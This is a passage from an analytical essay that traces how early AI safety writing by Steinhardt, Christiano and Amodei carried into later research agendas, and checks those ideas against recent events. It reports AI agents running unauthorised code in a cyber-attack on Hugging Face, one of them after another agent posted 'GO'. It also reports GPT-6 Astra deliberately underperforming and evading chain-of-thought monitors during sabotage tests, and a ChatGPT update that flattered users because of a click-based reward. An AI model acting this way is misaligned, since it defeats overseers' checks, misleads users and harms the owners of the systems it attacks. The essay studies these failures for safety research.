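The agents also influenced each other, which Steinhardt's account of a single powerful system leaves out. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Others read the board and refused to take part. A wrong goal shared by every copy of a model would not explain why some agents took part and others refused.

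The incident was also a cyber-attack, so two of Steinhardt's five dangers occurred together, with one causing the other.

Steinhardt had suggested that a machine's abilities might change too quickly for engineers to learn by trial and error. OpenAI missed early signs, since one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May. But after the attack it could still isolate the model, delay training and strengthen its controls. It also found that its existing monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if they had turned it on for these tests. With the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get, attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Much of the remedy was therefore ordinary safety engineering, which Steinhardt wanted engineers to apply to AI as they do to bridges.

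These last findings are OpenAI's own. The outside researchers spent six days at the company, unpaid, looked mostly at events from 7 to 13 July and did not assess its safeguards. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they wrote that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Nobody independent has confirmed the explanation based on training. According to The Decoder, METR, where two of the three researchers work, has called for investigations with enough access to trace such behaviour to particular training runs.

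### A gap in young people's employment

Steinhardt wrote that automation was already reducing the number of jobs and feared that AI might do so too quickly for governments to respond. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for such effects in the payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread loss of jobs.

The researchers did find a gap among workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap had widened steadily since they first reported it in August 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

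The 19% is the gap in employment between the exposed and less exposed occupations, not the share of these young people who lost their jobs. Suppose employment in both groups starts at 100. If it rises to 110 in the less exposed occupations, a 19% gap puts the exposed ones at about 89, a fall of 11%. If it rises to 125, the same gap puts the exposed ones at about 101, so their employment hasn't fallen.

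AI may not be the only cause. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google attributed the original finding to interest rates. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other studies have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was not released until the end of November 2022, so any decline that began earlier must have another explanation. American interest rates had been rising since March of that year. But higher interest rates alone don't easily explain a gap that kept widening for years and affected mainly the young.

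If AI is responsible, it is partly in the way Steinhardt described, with employers needing fewer people for work that software can do. But the sudden rise in unemployment that made this a global danger in his essay has not happened, and a gap that opens over several years gives governments more time to respond than he feared they would have.

### Reasoning that became harder to monitor

Steinhardt thought people might lose the ability to understand or intervene in AI systems as the systems became more complex. He expected transparency to be particularly hard to achieve in systems that reach a decision through a long series of steps.

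For a while, language models developed in a more encouraging direction. Many now write out their intermediate steps in something close to ordinary English before they answer. This chain of thought is far easier to read than the numbers inside the model, and investigators used it to learn what the agents in the Hugging Face incident were trying to do. It isn't a complete record, since a model may leave out what determined its answer.

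In September 2026 OpenAI reported that this advantage was shrinking. Its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which The Stack quotes, describes a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well people and programs can monitor the model through its chain of thought. OpenAI had a commercial reason not to publish this, so the admission is more credible than a favourable result would be.

According to Sify, OpenAI's explanation is that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. In some tests, Astra deliberately did badly without the monitors noticing, and in others it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage. Researchers had told it to evade monitoring in these tests, so the results show that it can do these things but not whether it tends to. OpenAI also said that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to break safety restrictions.

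Steinhardt was right that opacity would remain a problem, but he expected it to come from complexity. Astra's reasoning can be hard to monitor even when each sentence is simple, because the text may not reveal what the model is doing. Researchers, several of them at OpenAI, gave a more specific warning in 2025, when they called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. No one has shown that people have lost control of part of an economy or a government because AI systems are opaque, the danger that concerned Steinhardt most.

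### A chatbot that flattered its users

In his posts on approval-directed agents, Christiano also predicted that an overseer who rated actions carelessly would get a lazy assistant and would soon notice. A deployed system tested this prediction in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT. Users quickly complained that it praised almost anything they wrote, including plainly bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

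The company first said that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. A few days later, it explained in more detail that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the clicks have a weight of w, the totals are:

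Honest reply: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

Flattering reply: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

Flattery earns more total reward once w, the weight on the clicks, is above 1/3, so the clicks can change the model's behaviour even while they count for less than the main reward.

The update had looked good in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It later said this was the wrong decision.

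Christiano expected laziness, but the chatbot became eager to please. The cause was still close to the one he described, because a click takes a moment, whereas his overseer Hugh was supposed to think for hours. He was right that people would notice, at least when the fault was this conspicuous. The trial is less reassuring, because its users had rated the new model favourably. Milder flattery might have pleased them just as much without causing complaints, and OpenAI would then have had little reason to withdraw the model.

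## What later problem lists took from these statements

A researcher today would probably call the flattering chatbot a case of reward hacking, one of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues listed in *Concrete Problems* in 2016. Steinhardt and Christiano, two of the paper's six authors, had each already published their own views on AI safety. Comparing the texts shows which of those views reached the paper's much larger audience and which came back in later lists.

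### Five problems for a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They sort accidents by what went wrong, using an office-cleaning robot as the example.

Negative side effects and reward hacking can both occur when a designer gives a robot the wrong objective. If the robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, it has no reason to avoid a vase in its way, and breaking the vase would be a negative side effect. In reward hacking, the robot finds an easy way to score well without doing the job. For example, if a designer notices that clean offices use more bleach and rewards the robot for using bleach, the robot could pour it down the drain.

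In other cases the designer knows the right objective, but consulting it often is impractical. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones. It could always get this right by asking everyone in the office about every object, but nobody would buy a robot that did so. Scalable oversight is the problem of getting good behaviour from a limited number of checks.

The last two problems are safe exploration and distributional shift. Safe exploration means trying new things while learning without doing something disastrous, such as putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Distributional shift occurs when a system's training data doesn't match the conditions where it is used, as when a robot trained on factory floors uses the same harsh chemicals in an office.

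For each problem, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reviewed earlier methods, proposed experiments, and acknowledged which methods would fail. For example, one way to limit side effects is to penalise a robot's "empowerment", which measures how much information its actions can pass into its surroundings. But a button that the robot can either press or leave alone counts as one bit, whether it controls a bedside lamp or the electricity of a million houses, so the penalty would treat the two buttons alike.

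### Amodei's reasons for writing the paper

In a conversation that Conn published in August 2016, Amodei said he had four or five kinds of failure in mind and had looked for research on them. He found a fair amount, but it was scattered across largely unrelated papers, and much of it was about particular applications. He wanted to bring this work together in a review and add an agenda that took account of the neural networks of the previous few years.

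He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but he wanted to work on failures that researchers could test in existing or near-future systems. He put great weight on what he called the "empirical feedback loop", in which a researcher predicts a fault, finds that the system shows only part of it, and tries again. When Olah announced the paper, he still called the five problems "forward thinking, long-term research questions".

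Amodei mentioned neither Steinhardt's essay nor Christiano's posts in the interview. This is only weak evidence against their influence, because people rarely list their references when interviewed, but it suggests that distributional shift had more than one origin. Amodei had trained speech recognisers that did very well on clear, unaccented speech and very badly on accents and background noise. The paper uses this example and leaves out the named-entity classifier from Steinhardt's essay.

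Amodei reported that the response was better than he had expected, even from Oren Etzioni. Etzioni was a prominent critic of worries about long-term AI risk and one of the two researchers who had called for safe autonomous agents in 1994. Amodei thought many doubters had not known how anyone could work on the subject. A list of problems with proposed experiments gave them something to write papers about. Steinhardt's essay had proposed directions but no experiments, which may be one reason far fewer people know it.

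### What happened to Steinhardt's nine points

*Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* listed four defects of learned models and five directions for research. Most of them appear in *Concrete Problems*, though only one of the defects is listed there as a separate problem.

| In the 2015 essay | In *Concrete Problems* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile models | Distributional shift | Carried over |
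| Poorly understood models | Models that can estimate how well they will do on new data | Became part of distributional shift |
| Monolithic models | Components with "contracts" stating when they work | Became part of distributional shift |
| Opaque models, and transparency as the remedy | One line in a list of related problems | Mostly dropped |
| Value learning | Some of the methods against side effects and reward hacking | No longer a separate topic |
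| Weakly supervised learning | One possible method for scalable oversight | Changed purpose |
| Formal specification and verification | A partial remedy for reward hacking | Dropped as a problem |
| Strategic assessment | One line each on policy, security and abuse | Dropped as a problem |
| – | Side effects and safe exploration | New |

In the row on contracts, a contract is a guarantee about what a software component will do with certain inputs. For most learned models, the only possible guarantee was good performance on new data with the same distribution as the training data, a condition that is hard to check and seldom true. Amodei and colleagues wanted models with guarantees that engineers could rely on more easily. On this point they cite a 2014 paper by D. Sculley and colleagues on the hidden drawbacks of machine learning, which Steinhardt had also cited to explain why monolithic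 models are hard to change.

Reward hacking has no row in the table because it matches none of the nine points, but it isn't entirely new. Both reward hacking and side effects fit one of the essay's five dangers, mis-optimisation, which is the pursuit of too narrow a goal. Amodei and colleagues split this danger into two mechanisms that someone could reproduce in a small simulation.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* praised a successful effort to formally verify an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but left out verification because it considered such proofs often infeasible for modern machine learning. It also left out strategic assessment because it chose to cover only accidents, though it supported research on economics, policy and security. This choice also excluded deliberate harm, such as cyber-attacks.

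A bigger omission was the essay's argument that advanced AI might need precautions beyond those of normal engineering. Amodei and colleagues thought that extreme scenarios were unnecessary for a productive discussion and could make it too speculative, so the paper leaves out Steinhardt's claim that machines acquire knowledge more easily than values. His co-authors used much more of the essay's half on normal engineering than of its half on catastrophes.

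*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* credits two "postings" as inspiration, and its reference list confirms that Steinhardt's essay is one of them. But it doesn't cite the essay in any of the sections on the five problems, so the links in individual rows of the table rest on shared authorship. The link is strongest for distributional shift, because that section also recommends estimating a model's errors from unlabelled data and cites what appears to be an early version of the paper by Steinhardt and Liang.

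### An evaluation that takes a few hours

Christiano's contribution is easier to trace. Amodei and colleagues introduce scalable oversight with a robot whose real objective is how happy the user would be after spending "a few hours looking at the result in detail". Hugh, the overseer in Christiano's posts, was also supposed to think for a few hours before rating an action. The paper doesn't cite the post about Hugh, but a footnote states that its main proposal for oversight "draws heavily on an informal essay" by one of the authors, and links to Christiano's blog. Because the footnote cites a source for one particular idea, it is much better evidence of his influence than the general acknowledgement.

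In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a system has to do well all the time but learns its reward only occasionally, so it looks for signs that predict the reward and are easier to check. Suppose a robot cleans 1,000 offices and a thorough inspection of each takes two hours. Inspecting all of them would take 2,000 hours, while inspecting 20 would take 40. From those 20, the robot may learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the inspection result quite well, and later that visible dirt, which it can check without bothering anyone, predicts it almost as well.

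Amodei and colleagues expected this to discourage cheating. A robot that sweeps dirt under the rug makes the room look clean without improving the inspection result, so it gains nothing and makes the room's appearance a less useful sign of that result. The approach makes careful judgements go further but doesn't make them more careful, so it depends on the inspector looking under the rug. If she doesn't, her result will match the room's appearance, and the robot will learn that hiding dirt is as good as removing it. The evaluators who passed faulty programs in the 2024 experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues were in much the same position as that inspector.

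"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested trying the method on Atari games with only a few requests for the score, and then perhaps on moving robots with rewards from people. Christiano, Amodei and others used both kinds of task in their 2017 experiments, where people also judged only a small part of what the agents did. Amodei had told his interviewer that the group intended to follow the agenda with papers on real systems. The 2017 experiments are similar enough to the proposal, and the two papers share enough authors, that they look like part of the same programme, although the experiments used choices between pairs of clips instead of occasional scores.

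Christiano's other term, informed oversight, entered the literature separately, through MIRI. MIRI's example was a system that writes a story and might also produce a report to help an overseer evaluate it. The overseer needs help to understand what she is judging, whereas the cleaning robot's owner in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" knows which objects are hers and only lacks time. Researchers now commonly use "scalable oversight", the term from "Concrete Problems", for both difficulties.

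### Where assistance games and value learning went

Amodei and colleagues cite cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) and the work on off switches by Hadfield-Menell and others, but discuss both under side effects. They reason that a side effect everyone likes is harmless, so a robot that understood people's interests would know which effects to avoid. They add that researchers are "still a long way away" from practical systems that can do this in general. This is another case of cited descent, and they also thank Hadfield-Menell for discussions.

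A neighbouring paragraph proposes that a robot should be uncertain about its reward and assume that random changes usually make things worse, so that it would avoid large effects until it knew more. This resembles the reasoning behind assistance games, but the paper cites no one for the idea. It mentions the work of Evans and colleagues on people who make systematic mistakes only in its description of what Bostrom's institute had been studying.

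All the ingredients of value learning are present, but a reader who went by the five headings would not find it. Transparency has no heading either. Olah, joint first author with Amodei, had already published on how to visualise what neural networks learn, but transparency gets only a single line, next to privacy and fairness. The lack of a heading is therefore poor evidence that the authors thought a topic unimportant.

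### Why citation counts miss blog posts

*Concrete Problems* lists 170 references and names two of them, Steinhardt's essay and Christiano's blog, as inspiration. A citation count gives these two no more weight than any paper cited in passing.

The blog is even less well represented than this suggests, because its single entry covers the whole site. The post behind the section on oversight isn't in the reference list, since its address appears only in the footnote. A database built from reference lists would record one citation for the website and none for any particular post, including the one on approval-directed agents.

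Blog posts also change dates and titles as they move between sites. Steinhardt cited three of Christiano's posts and dated one, *The Steering Problem*, to 2015, though the original and the abridged copy are both from other years. A program that matches references by title and year could easily mistake these for different works. An accurate count would require searching for every copy of every post.

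Formal papers then get the credit for ideas they absorb. Someone who learns about semi-supervised reinforcement learning from *Concrete Problems* will naturally cite that paper and not the post, however much of the idea came from the post. Citation totals can also overstate a famous text's influence, because many researchers cite a well-known agenda in their opening sentence merely to show that safety matters. Comparing the totals of a famous paper and a blog post would mostly measure how academics cite. The footnotes and acknowledgements are more informative.

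### A list from 2021 that is closer to the essay

Steinhardt and John Schulman, two of the four people who wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, had also worked on *Concrete Problems*. Hendrycks and colleagues divided the subject into robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety. They wrote the paper after large language models had appeared, and thought these models raised new hazards.

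Parts of the introduction closely resemble the 2015 essay. Steinhardt had complained that learned models have "no modularity or encapsulation", and the later text says they have "neither modularity nor encapsulation". It also calls the models fragile and their weights inscrutable, and predicts that future systems will be more "agent-like" and do open-ended tasks, two traits Steinhardt had used to explain why AI would be hard to control. Steinhardt co-wrote the later text, so it is much more likely that he brought the wording with him than that another writer chose it independently, though modularity and encapsulation are ordinary terms in software engineering.

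The four areas also restore several topics that *Concrete Problems* had left out or reduced to a line. Alignment includes building models that represent "hard-to-specify human values", which amounts to value learning. External safety includes using machine learning to defend against cyber-attacks, a technical version of one of the essay's strategic concerns. Monitoring includes inspecting models for hidden functions. For example, someone might secretly train a face-recognition system at a door to admit anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery. Transparency in 2015 had meant understanding how a model reaches its decisions, which would help with this kind of inspection.

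Steinhardt's complaint that nobody could tell when a model would work became a research problem about calibration. If a weather model is calibrated, it rains on about 70 of every 100 days for which the model forecasts a 70% chance of rain. People can then judge how far to trust its forecasts. Hendrycks and colleagues thought the harder task was to keep models calibrated on data unlike their training data, though many models were overconfident even on familiar data.

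They also asked for research on "competent errors", in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to do the wrong thing. A digital assistant might be able to book a flight with a credit card but choose the wrong destination. This is probably the closest either list comes to the essay's asymmetry between knowledge and values. If an assistant couldn't operate the booking page, its wrong predictions would soon reveal the problem, but an assistant that books the wrong city may detect no error. The resemblance is loose because the error could come from a misheard word rather than a wrong goal.

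The case for starting early had also become stronger. In 2015 Steinhardt told people who wanted to wait that researchers already understood some of the risks. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that waiting is itself harmful, because unsafe choices become embedded in a design. They cited a report for the US Department of Defense which found that about 75% of the most critical safety decisions come early in a system's development. They added that solutions need time as well as experts. For example, a proof of the four-colour theorem published in the 19th century stood for years before anyone found the flaw.

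The 75% figure is about earlier kinds of engineering, and developers can retrain a model more easily than they can rebuild an aircraft. But the point about time doesn't depend on the figure, since a safety method that nobody has yet attacked may just be new.

The field had grown, and language models had made questions about values and honesty much more practical, which may be why all these topics returned. Steinhardt may also have had more influence as one of four authors than he had as one of six. The overlap in authorship isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

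### Engineering and philosophy

Steinhardt later described the disagreement that runs through all these lists. In *More Is Different for AI*, the introduction to a series of posts, he distinguished two approaches to thinking about the risks of machine learning. The first, which he called Engineering, involves looking at faults in past and present systems and asking which will get worse. The second, Philosophy, involves starting with very advanced systems and relying on thought experiments, such as Bostrom's machine that turns everything into paperclips.

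Engineers and philosophers both worry about wrong objectives, but for different reasons. An engineer may point to a recommendation system that already promotes the wrong things, and a philosopher to an argument that any powerful machine with a slightly wrong goal would be dangerous. Both also care about unfamiliar data. A philosopher may expect more training data to fix most of the errors of self-driving cars, but worry about situations for which people can't provide the right answers even in principle.

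Steinhardt wrote that he had started out mostly on the Engineering side. He estimated the typical machine learning researcher's sympathy for Philosophy at about 0%, and his own was higher. He had come to think that these researchers greatly underrated Philosophy and that philosophers still underrated experiments, and he was not satisfied with either approach.

His main reason was that machine learning systems had repeatedly gained new kinds of ability as they grew, so he expected future systems to differ in kind from present ones. Some of their failures might not exist in any current system and might appear too quickly for researchers to wait and see. He therefore disagreed with Amodei's 2016 preference for scenarios that researchers could already build. He also went back to his own essay, which had made two points that were missing from the five problems. It had warned that rapid change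 might rule out trial and error, and it had recommended thought experiments as part of strategic assessment.

Steinhardt nevertheless held that well-chosen experiments on current systems can reveal a lot about future ones. This is a little hard to reconcile with the claim that future systems will be different in kind, because researchers have to choose the experiments before they know which differences will matter. His answer was to combine thought experiments with what is known about people and existing systems, since each source misleads in a different way. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't settle what to believe when the three sources disagree.

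### Oversight and assessment by 2025

By 2025 some AI developers no longer expected human overseers to be sufficient for very powerful systems. People find it harder to supervise a system the more its abilities exceed their own, especially if it works very fast and in many copies. These developers planned to use AI to help with the supervision. The owner of the cleaning robot didn't need such help, but Hugh did, and in 2014 Christiano had proposed that Hugh consult copies of Arthur while rating Arthur. Without a citation this is only a resemblance, and by 2025 researchers could have met the idea in many later papers. The Google DeepMind researchers who tested MONA did cite approval-direction in 2025.

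The same developers thought that very powerful systems could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they preferred safety measures they could deploy at short notice. This is hard to reconcile with the advice of Hendrycks and colleagues to wait some time before relying on new solutions, because a method chosen in a hurry may not have been in use long enough for its failures to become publicly known.

Strategic assessment, which *Concrete Problems* had reduced to a few lines, has since become regular work, though mostly outside the lists of technical problems. The AI Security Institute's hacking tests and the payroll studies of young workers are the kind of research Steinhardt asked for. But governments and economists had good reasons to do this research without reading his essay, so the resemblance doesn't show that he influenced them.
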